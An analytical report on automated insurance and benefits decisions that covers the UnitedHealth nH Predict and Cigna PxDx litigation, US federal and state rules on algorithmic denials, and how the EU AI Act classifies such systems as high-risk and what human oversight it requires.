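The plaintiffs, relying partly on reporting by the health news outlet STAT, allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff held to that target would have almost no room to act on what they learned about a patient, even if a doctor signed every denial.

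UnitedHealth denies this. In the process it describes, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. The director reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth says the director does not rely on nH Predict. In a statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the company called the tool a guide that helps it inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need.

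UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review, but says they make the final choice using clinical judgment. The tool could influence denials through those dates even if no director sees its forecast. Suppose two patients have the same needs, but the tool projects a stay of 14 days for one and 24 for the other, and their coordinators schedule reviews to match. A director might stop the first patient's coverage on day 14, while nobody questions the second patient's stay until day 24. If the director judges medical need correctly, the earlier review can only end unnecessary care sooner. But if directors make mistakes, patients with short projections face those mistakes earlier and probably more often.

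Patients have trouble finding out which account is true. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, alleges that after each denial she asked for the name of the doctor who had decided she no longer needed care, and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her. Data on how often directors approve the cases that coordinators refer, how long they spend on each, and whether coverage tends to end on the projected day would be better evidence than an organisation chart that places a physician above each denial.

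### What the 90% figure shows

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure often repeated in news reports and court papers. Their only support is an allegation, "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed in internal appeals or by administrative law judges, which is a reversal rate rather than an error rate. UnitedHealth denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and says the figure seems to describe Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market, not its own.

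Even a reliable reversal rate of 90% would barely narrow the range of possible error rates across all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 500, and 450 of those appeals succeed. The error rate is presumably somewhere between 4.5%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and 99.5%, if all of those denials were wrong.

The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That number comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. Combining it with the 90% figure would mix two groups of patients.

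The figure also does not measure the tool's accuracy. A reviewer who reverses a denial has found that the patient needed care, perhaps from records the insurer had not seen, but has not tested the tool's forecast. Testing nH Predict would require comparing the projected days with the days patients actually needed. Denials make that comparison difficult. If a patient's coverage ends on the projected day and she goes home because she cannot pay, her record will show a stay of the projected length, and the forecast will look accurate even if she needed more care.

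The named plaintiffs had mixed results when they appealed. Darlene Buckner won approval for nursing care the day after a hospital case worker appealed for her. Kell won her first appeal to an independent reviewer, but UnitedHealth had already sent another denial for the following period, and she lost a later appeal. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost several appeals to independent reviewers. These few cases can't establish a rate either, but they show that independent reviewers sometimes agreed with the company's denials.

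Somewhat better evidence of a change comes from a Senate subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and procedures, so we can't tell from the increase how much nH Predict contributed. We also can't tell from it how many of the additional denials were wrong.

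### Lokken in court

Medicare patients must normally finish a long series of appeals before they can sue. None of the *Lokken* plaintiffs had done so, but Judge John Tunheim excused them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the end. Tunheim reasoned that, if this was true, the appeals were futile because no patient could obtain the final decision needed to sue. He also reasoned that the delay could cause harm that a later payment would not repair, since some patients who went without care had deteriorated or died.

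Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides (preempts) state law on matters that Medicare standards already cover. They included claims that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith and had broken state laws requiring reasonable handling of insurance claims. To decide those, he would have had to judge whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. But federal rules already regulate how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions.

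The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without setting its own standards for Medicare. Mealey's (2025) reported that in August 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky used similar reasoning to let part of a lawsuit against the insurer Humana proceed.

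The contract claims therefore depend on whether staff and physicians made the decisions, and the patients' need for care is largely irrelevant. If a careful physician wrongly denied a stay, the insurer would still have kept its promise. The right also depends on the insurer's wording, so a company that accurately described its use of software in its plan documents might avoid this kind of claim without changing how it handles cases.

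The parties have since disputed what evidence UnitedHealth must produce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by the magistrate judge on 9 March, required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluations and disciplinary records of the staff who recommend care, which are directly relevant to the alleged 1% target. It may withhold the tool's source code and underlying data. Their absence would be a serious gap if the case were about the tool's accuracy, but it matters less here because the dispute is about who made the decisions. The order did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage.

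UnitedHealth also won permission to add a defence that courts may not award damages that would in effect change a rate filed with a regulator. The patients had objected in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised this defence a year too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September records the ruling and sets a deadline of 14 October for the plaintiffs to disclose their experts. When UnitedHealth filed its answer on 4 September, the court had not certified a class, so the case formally concerned only the named patients.

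### Cigna's PxDx procedure

The dispute over Cigna, another large insurer, concerns doctors' signatures on denials of claims selected by software. The software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), picks out claims where the patient's diagnosis is not one that Cigna accepts for the procedure. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials, in batches according to ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated the system in 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats ProPublica's finding that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

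At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. The 1.2 seconds is an average, and a doctor who took a minute to sign a batch of 50 claims would have the same average, possibly without looking at any individual claim.

A signature given this way is not a useful human review, because the doctor has the authority to reject a denial but has seen nothing that could give her a reason to. Suppose a clinic enters the code for tiredness on a claim for a blood test, and the patient's file shows that she has a bone disease for which Cigna would cover the test. The code doesn't match the test, but the denial is still wrong, and only someone who opened the file would discover that.

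Cigna's approach has some merit. If its doctors have concluded after proper study that a test is useless for a certain diagnosis, making another doctor reach the same conclusion 10,000 times wastes money that members ultimately pay. The doctors made the medical judgment when they wrote the list. But this argument works only when the code describes the patient correctly and completely, which is similar to the assumption Michigan made about quarterly wages. Telling the clinic about the mismatch and inviting a correction before denying the claim might be a cheaper safeguard than having a doctor review each claim.

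Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. Although a denial may leave the patient with the bill, Cigna has said publicly that it does not stop anyone from receiving care, because the company applies PxDx after treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed comparison of codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though it does not make forecasts as nH Predict does.

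### Kisting-Leung in court

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members of employer health plans sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that its policies promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna's physician reviewers of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

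In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The court dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal statute that covers employer plans. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three plaintiffs kept a separate ERISA claim that Cigna breached its duties in handling their insurance claims, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

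Courthouse News Service reported that the other three, including Kisting-Leung herself, lost their claims because Cigna said it had not used PxDx on them. If a denial letter does not mention the software, the patient cannot know whether she has a case, and she may have to sue to find out from the insurer's lawyers.

The court has not decided whether a batch signature counts as a medical director's decision. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers had agreed to question its witnesses only once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

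### The Medicare Advantage rules

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are more specific than either company's promises. Under 42 CFR 422.101, an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary must consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and her clinical notes. Under 42 CFR 422.566, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review any full or partial denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The reviewer need not examine the patient. Approvals don't require this review, so software can grant a request by itself.

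The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 how these rules apply to algorithms. Insurers may use software to assist with coverage decisions, but they break the rules if they base a decision on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's circumstances. In an example very close to *Lokken*, CMS said that an insurer may use a tool to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Before sending a notice ending coverage, the insurer must reassess the patient's condition and find that she no longer meets the requirements for that level of care.

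This guidance would protect the patient with the infected wound if the insurer follows it. UnitedHealth describes a process that seems to comply, while the plaintiffs describe one that clearly doesn't. CMS can audit insurers, fine them and stop them from enrolling new members. The patient can appeal her own denial, but she will have difficulty enforcing the rule in court. Tunheim treated these federal standards as a reason to dismiss her state-law claims about unreasonable denials, without replacing them with a federal claim.

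### California's SB 1120 and other state laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that the state regulates. An insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software that assists the reviewer must also use information about the individual patient, not just group data.

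The ban on decisions by software does not mention approvals, so an insurer can apparently still automate them. A stricter reading is possible, because the Act reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians without limiting this to unfavourable ones. Under that reading, most patients would wait longer for approval without gaining anything.

SB 1120 covers reviews both before and after treatment. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would not have considered any patient's history, so her signature should not be enough to deny claims under plans the Act covers. The state's two insurance regulators enforce the Act and can inspect the software and impose penalties, but the Act does not give patients a new right to sue. It also sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators would have to detect denials signed without review from records of what the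 doctors opened and how quickly they worked.

Other states passed related laws in 2025, several of which apply from 2026. They focus on the denial itself, whereas the EU AI Act puts certain insurance software in its high-risk category. Their wording differs in ways that could affect patients:

- Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This resembles Michigan's rule that an employee must independently determine fraud, and it would apply equally to a recommendation from a nurse.
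- Texas bars companies that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The state's insurance commissioner may inspect how they use such systems. Administrative support and fraud detection remain permitted.
- Nebraska provides that an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds. An insurer could argue that a doctor's brief look at the result supplies a second basis.
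- Maryland has restrictions similar to California's and also requires insurers to report to its insurance regulator whether they used AI in adverse decisions. This gives the regulator a way to find cases without waiting for complaints.

All four laws restrict denials but let insurers automate approvals, and each state's insurance regulator is the main enforcer. The Texas wording looks the strictest, but its effect depends largely on what "partly" means. The word might cover a denial by a physician who has read a software summary, since the system arguably contributed to the result. If it covers only systems that issue part of the decision, insurers can continue much as before.

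None of these laws covers everyone with private insurance. As *Lokken* shows, the Medicare Act overrides state rules about coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. ERISA prevents states from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even if a company such as Cigna processes the claims. Federal rules require employer plans to consult a suitable health professional when a patient appeals a denial that involved medical judgment, but not when they first decide the claim. A worker who never appeals may therefore never have a clinician look at her case.

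### WISeR: prior approval in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and has seldom required approval in advance. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for wounds, some implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

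Software may approve a request, but a clinician with appropriate expertise must make any decision not to pay, applying Medicare's existing coverage rules. Providers can resubmit a refused request with more evidence. A provider who delivers the service without approval faces a review before Medicare pays, and can appeal if Medicare refuses payment. CMS oversees the companies by auditing them and measuring their performance.

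The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent care that does not meet its rules, and CMS adjusts the payment for quality. This can reward them for finding waste, but a company that wrongly refuses a treatment may also record a saving if the patient's doctor gives up. The clinician who signs the refusal works for, or under contract to, the company that gains from it. Requiring that signature does little about the incentive unless CMS also checks a random sample of refusals, including those where nobody resubmitted the request.

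Patients in the pilot can make a due process argument that Cigna's members cannot, because traditional Medicare is a government program and due process applies even when private companies do some of the work. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court applied due process to Medicare hearings run by people whom private insurers had chosen, and found the hearings adequate. A patient seeking approval for new treatment would still have to address the second holding in *Sullivan*, that a person may have no property interest in care until she has shown that it is necessary.

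### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the department considered too burdensome, and called for legislation to override state rules that conflict with federal policy. It did not name SB 1120 or the other health insurance laws, and an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

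State health insurance rules would be harder to override than most state rules, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 a federal statute does not override state laws regulating insurance unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override them by saying so clearly. Arizona's law might survive even a broad ban on state AI rules, because it requires a medical director to judge each denial whether or not the insurer used a computer.

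## EU AI Act: which decision systems count as high-risk

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. Unlike Arizona's rule on insurers' denials, this requirement therefore depends on the software an organisation uses. Two benefits offices that make the same mistake may have very different duties if their software works differently or its makers intended it for different purposes.

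A provider first checks whether its system is an AI system, then whether it is high-risk under either of the two routes in Article 6. For software that decides about benefits, credit or insurance, the relevant route is usually Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system on that list may still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it performs minor or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people.

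The most detailed official interpretation of this test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The public could comment until 23 July, according to the page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national regulators are expected to follow them, so a provider who departs from them takes a risk.

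### Whether the software is an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to. Nearly all decision software produces such outputs with some autonomy, so most disputes will be about whether the software infers how to generate them.

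Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes software that only executes rules written by people from the definition of an AI system. The bus driver's case might therefore fall outside the Act if her agency's program only looks up her wages and marks the claim for denial when they exceed $1,500, because a programmer wrote that rule. If the agency instead trains a model on 50,000 old claims, and the model works out which combinations of employer, pay pattern and household tend to go with overpayments, it is an AI system because nobody wrote the rule it applies. The driver could lose her allowance because of her employer's data-entry mistake under either design.

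The exclusion has a reasonable basis. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, lists the risks that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. Anyone who can read a fixed rule can work out what it will do in any case, which is often impossible with a learned model. But this helps only if someone with a reason to object gets to read the rule, and most of the people affected in Arkansas and Michigan did not.

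Software can be an AI system without machine learning. Recital 12 also covers techniques that infer from encoded knowledge, and the Act has a separate data-quality rule for high-risk systems whose makers did not train a model. The 2026 regulation added a list of AI technologies that includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". An expert system typically stores specialists' knowledge as rules, and a separate program selects the rules relevant to a case and combines them to reach a conclusion. The list is meant to help authorities approve the bodies that certify AI products. It doesn't change the definition of an AI system, but it shows that lawmakers regard some rule-based software as AI. The definition and the list leave unclear when a large set of handwritten rules becomes an expert system.

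### The two routes in Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Some medical devices meet this test. Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and migration. Benefits, credit and insurance are in point 5. The Annex III list is exhaustive, so software with an unlisted use isn't high-risk, even if it does comparable harm, unless the Commission adds that use.

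Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the draft, a general office assistant is high-risk if its brochure shows a caseworker using it to decide benefit claims, even if its terms of service forbid that use. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, thinks this standard may be hard to meet for makers of general-purpose AI, who often advertise their products for work in recruitment or government. If the brochure did not show that use and the terms clearly forbade it, a benefits office that adapted the assistant to judge eligibility could itself become the provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties.

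A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting the work among several programs. If one program extracts facts from a claim, another scores it and a third drafts the refusal, the European Commission would treat them as a single system when their combined output materially influences the decision.

### What point 5 of Annex III covers

Three parts of point 5 matter for decisions about benefits, credit and insurance. The fourth deals with emergency calls and emergency patient triage.

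- **Public benefits, point 5(a).** This covers systems intended for use "by public authorities or on behalf of public authorities" to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services". It also covers systems intended "to grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim such benefits and services".
- **Credit, point 5(b).** This covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". It makes an exception for "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies.
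- **Insurance, point 5(c).** This covers systems intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons", but only "in the case of life and health insurance".

The European Commission reads the part on public benefits broadly, so that evaluating eligibility includes deciding how much someone receives. A system that evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if a person or another program makes the award. Unemployment, sickness, housing and long-term care benefits count, but tax relief doesn't. If an authority delegates the work to a private contractor, the contractor is acting on the authority's behalf.

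The part on credit is narrower, covering only access to services that people need to take a full part in society, such as a mortgage, a bank account, a rented home or electricity. Holiday loans and premium credit cards fall outside it. So does a system that only sets the price of a loan, even if it relies on a credit score from another system. The exclusion for pricing seems hard to justify from the borrower's side, since an interest rate of 35% may exclude her as effectively as a refusal. But the system that produced her score would still be high-risk, and so would a system that both scored borrowers and set prices.

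The fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. A tool that checks payslips for forgery qualifies, and the bank may use its result when deciding whether to lend. An applicant whose genuine payslip is flagged as forged could therefore be refused a mortgage even though no high-risk system was involved.

Only the part on credit contains an exception for fraud detection. A health insurer's pricing system is high-risk even if it also has a feature for catching fraud, and point 5(a) has no exception for software that looks for benefit fraud. Recital 58 refers to fraud in financial services, and the Commission's draft gives benefit-fraud flags as an example of high-risk use. An agency might still cite the recital, because the Commission at one point reads it as meaning that fraud detection is not high-risk in general.

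### Whether a human decision-maker changes the classification

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In the European Commission's view, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement "cannot change the purpose and area" in which someone is meant to use it. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefits and recommends an answer to a case handler, who then decides. Another example is software that flags possibly fraudulent benefit claims for a case handler to investigate, which is high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny and delay.

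This reading is sensible because human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk. If appointing a reviewer took a system out of the category, an agency could appoint someone who is neither competent nor able to override the system, and the rules requiring both would not apply. The distinction between automated decisions and decision support, which matters so much under the GDPR, therefore has little effect on whether the AI Act's duties apply. An office has a high-risk system whether its caseworkers approve every proposed denial or it sends the denials out unread.

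Human involvement may still help a provider show that the software does only a minor task and so qualifies for an exemption.

### The exemptions for minor and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if its provider intends it for any one of these tasks:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates. Software that returns incomplete forms to applicants may qualify. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it affects what the official will read.
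- **Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete**, such as making the wording of a decision clearer without changing anyone's rights.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** A benefits office could use such a system to check whether its staff had decided similar cases differently. The software may not replace or influence the earlier decisions without proper human review, and for the European Commission that means looking again at the evidence behind them as well as at what the software found.
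- **A preparatory task**, such as translating an application or finding the relevant law.

The Commission wants regulators to interpret these exemptions narrowly, on the principle that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. In its examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt because it only retrieves a fact from the file. The chatbot is high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, because its answer may settle the case.

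The draft is less convincing about summaries. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that she must review the relevant information in the reports herself. If page 14 of a 20-page report states that a man cannot stand for more than ten minutes and the summary omits this, an official with 15 minutes for the case will probably rely on the summary and refuse him. The exemption depends on her reading the material that the agency bought the software to save her from reading. The provider also has to classify the system before anyone uses it, so it can't know whether officials will follow its instructions for review. This is the point in the test where a human review step can keep software out of the high-risk category, and automation bias is a good reason to doubt that the step will work as described.

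None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting which applicants are hiding income is profiling, but sorting them by age isn't necessarily. The exemptions make sense for software that leaves the judgment to an official, but a profile is already a judgment about the person, and an official who sees a high fraud score before opening the file may find it hard to ignore. Profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A shop that profiles customers to choose advertisements doesn't need an exemption, because that use isn't on the Annex III list.

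Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system or putting it into service, and register it in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in 2026 but reduced the information providers must submit. A regulator can ask for the documents, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. Regulators act only after the provider has decided, so a wrongly exempted system could process many claims before a regulator looked at it.

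### Five systems put through the test

The table applies the test to five systems as if they operated in the EU. The answers for the first two depend mainly on the definition of an AI system, and the answer for the last depends mainly on what "risk assessment" means.

| System | AI system? | Within point 5? | Exempt under Article 6(3)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas's home-care formula | Probably not | Yes, if it is AI | No | Probably not high-risk (uncertain) |
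| Michigan's logic trees | Probably not | Yes, if they are AI | No | Probably not high-risk (uncertain) |
| Learned model ranking benefit recipients for fraud checks | Yes | Yes | No, because it profiles people | High-risk |
| Bank's learned payment-fraud flag | Yes | No | Not relevant | Not high-risk |
| Private health insurer's claim-denial tool | Depends on the tool | Probably not | Not relevant | Probably not high-risk (uncertain) |

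Recital 12 excludes Arkansas's formula if people alone wrote the rules that sorted recipients into groups, but it is unclear whether they did. Suppose researchers had a computer search thousands of patient records for the answers that best predicted how much care people used, then published the result as a fixed set of rules. The state's software would only be following those rules, but people alone would not have defined them. Idaho's budget tool raises the same question more sharply because officials built it from earlier records. A court could reasonably hold either that the inference must happen when the software handles a case or that inference during development is enough.

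If the formula were an AI system, it would count as high-risk, because the European Commission gives the allocation of limited home-care hours among eligible people as an example of high-risk use. No exemption would apply, because the formula fixed the hours. The nurse's visit would not change the classification.

**Michigan's logic trees.** MiDAS followed rules that people had written, which makes it look like the software that recital 12 excludes. People had decided beforehand that failing to answer a questionnaire indicated fraud, and the software applied their decision to everyone who didn't reply. The best counterargument therefore seems weak. It is that MiDAS resembled an expert system because it started from facts such as an unanswered questionnaire and reached a conclusion about the claimant's state of mind.

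If MiDAS were an AI system, it would be high-risk because the agency used it to reclaim unemployment benefits. The exception for financial fraud would not apply, because it covers only credit. If the agency added a learned model to choose which claimants received the questionnaire, the Commission's rule about linked components would probably make the whole system high-risk, including the old logic trees.

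Two of the most harmful systems in this field might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules because they were so simple. They would still be subject to other law, including the GDPR and each country's administrative law. But an agency that replaced a crude rule with a more accurate learned model would take on new duties, which creates a slightly perverse incentive to keep the crude rule.

**A learned model that ranks benefit recipients for fraud checks.** This is the clearest of the five cases. The model infers from past cases which recipients are likely to have committed fraud, so it is an AI system. In its example about flagged claims, the European Commission rejects the argument that a model doesn't evaluate eligibility if it only chooses whom to investigate and leaves the rest to investigators. The Commission also names being singled out for inspection as one of the harms that point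 5(a) addresses. Although the example concerns applications and this model ranks existing recipients, the Commission's reasoning extends to whether benefits continue, and the Act itself refers to revoking and reclaiming them.

The agency might next claim that ranking is a preparatory task. This would probably fail because a ranking evaluates each case. Profiling also rules the claim out, and the model profiles people because it uses personal data to predict how they behave. The only remaining uncertainty is that the guidelines are a draft and the Court of Justice has not ruled.

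Suppose a bank's model blocks a customer's €3,000 payment because she normally spends €40 at a time and is sending the money abroad at night. The model is an AI system and may well profile her. But it doesn't assess whether she can repay a debt, so it falls outside point 5(b) and the bank doesn't need the fraud exception. The Commission thinks that the exception doesn't cover software that screens for money laundering, but that this software also falls outside point 5(b) unless the bank also intends it to assess credit.

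The Act fairly clearly places a benefits agency's fraud-detection software in the high-risk category and a bank's outside it. This may seem unfair to a bank customer whose account stays frozen for two weeks over a payment she really made, since her position is much like that of a benefit recipient whom the agency wrongly suspects of fraud.

A private health insurer's claim-denial tool is probably an AI system if it makes forecasts from earlier cases, as nH Predict does, but probably not if it only compares diagnosis codes with a list, as Cigna's PxDx reportedly does. Even if the tool is an AI system, the European Commission says that claims management falls outside point 5(c), which covers "risk assessment and pricing". The Commission distinguishes assessing a person's risk, in order to decide whether to insure her and on what terms, from checking whether the policy covers a particular claim.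 Claims management is excluded even though it might affect how much use she gets from her insurance.

That fits the ordinary meaning of the words, since insurers usually assess risk before they agree to cover it. But elsewhere the draft defines risk assessment as evaluating someone's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to "deliver" insurance services. A patient's lawyer could argue that an insurer does this when it predicts that the patient should recover in 17 days and stops paying on day 17. The final guidelines could resolve this inconsistency, but until then one can say only that such a system is probably not high-risk.

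The tool might be high-risk if the insurer were working for the state, as in a European counterpart of Medicare Advantage, because point 5(a) covers healthcare services and anyone acting on a public authority's behalf. It would not be high-risk when the insurer applied it to an ordinary private policy.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force from 27 July. The duties for systems on the Annex III list now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

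The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then publishes officially, can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Parliament and the Council also pointed to missing guidance and to member states that had not set up their regulators in time. They concluded that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the delay.

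This argument has some merit. A small company that designs its record-keeping and testing in 2026 might have to redo the work when a standard appears in 2027, and without a national regulator it would have nobody to ask. But standards only make compliance easier; they aren't a precondition for it. A benefits office can measure how often its fraud model is wrong, and give its reviewers the authority to reject a flag, without a standard. Meanwhile, people whose claims go through these systems wait longer for protection.

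The extra time may also fail to solve the problem. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, with the rest still in development. If the standards are late again, providers will have the same argument for a further delay. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the standards process has drawn criticism for its secrecy. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, observed that in the same week that the deadlines moved, the Commission produced the guidance industry had asked for. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

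For some systems already in use, the postponement lasts much longer than 16 months. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the rules apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of such systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

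The 2030 date was already in the original Act, but moving the start date lets many more systems benefit from it. Under the original timetable, a fraud-ranking model that a benefits office introduces in January 2027 would have been a new system, subject to the duties from its first day. Now it counts as an existing system, so the office has until August 2030 to comply. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in the same month may never have to comply, as long as the design stays substantially the same.

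The leniency also extends to copies, because under the regulation's preamble it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model entered the EU market. If a company sells a scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same system to fifty others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, including ones that would make the system more accurate. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change in its design. Lenders regularly update their credit scoring models, so the answer could determine whether older systems ever come under the rules.

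## EU AI Act: what human oversight requires

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the organisation that makes it, to design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to assign people who are fit to do so (Article 26). Neither duty starts before December 2027 for benefits, credit or insurance software.

### What the provider must build in

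*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, begins with a general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the provider must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A seller of fraud-detection software can easily foresee that some busy offices will confirm every flag without reading the file, so it arguably can't defend a poor design by saying that reviewers were supposed to read it.

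Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It could build a screen that shows the wage record beside the fraud score, and instruct the benefits office to have a second caseworker agree before payments stop. Recital 73 of the Act adds that some systems should have constraints they cannot override themselves. For example, benefits software might be unable to suspend a payment until a caseworker has entered a reason.

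The provider must also enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults.** The bus driver's caseworker would need to know that the software can't tell one month's pay from three.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.
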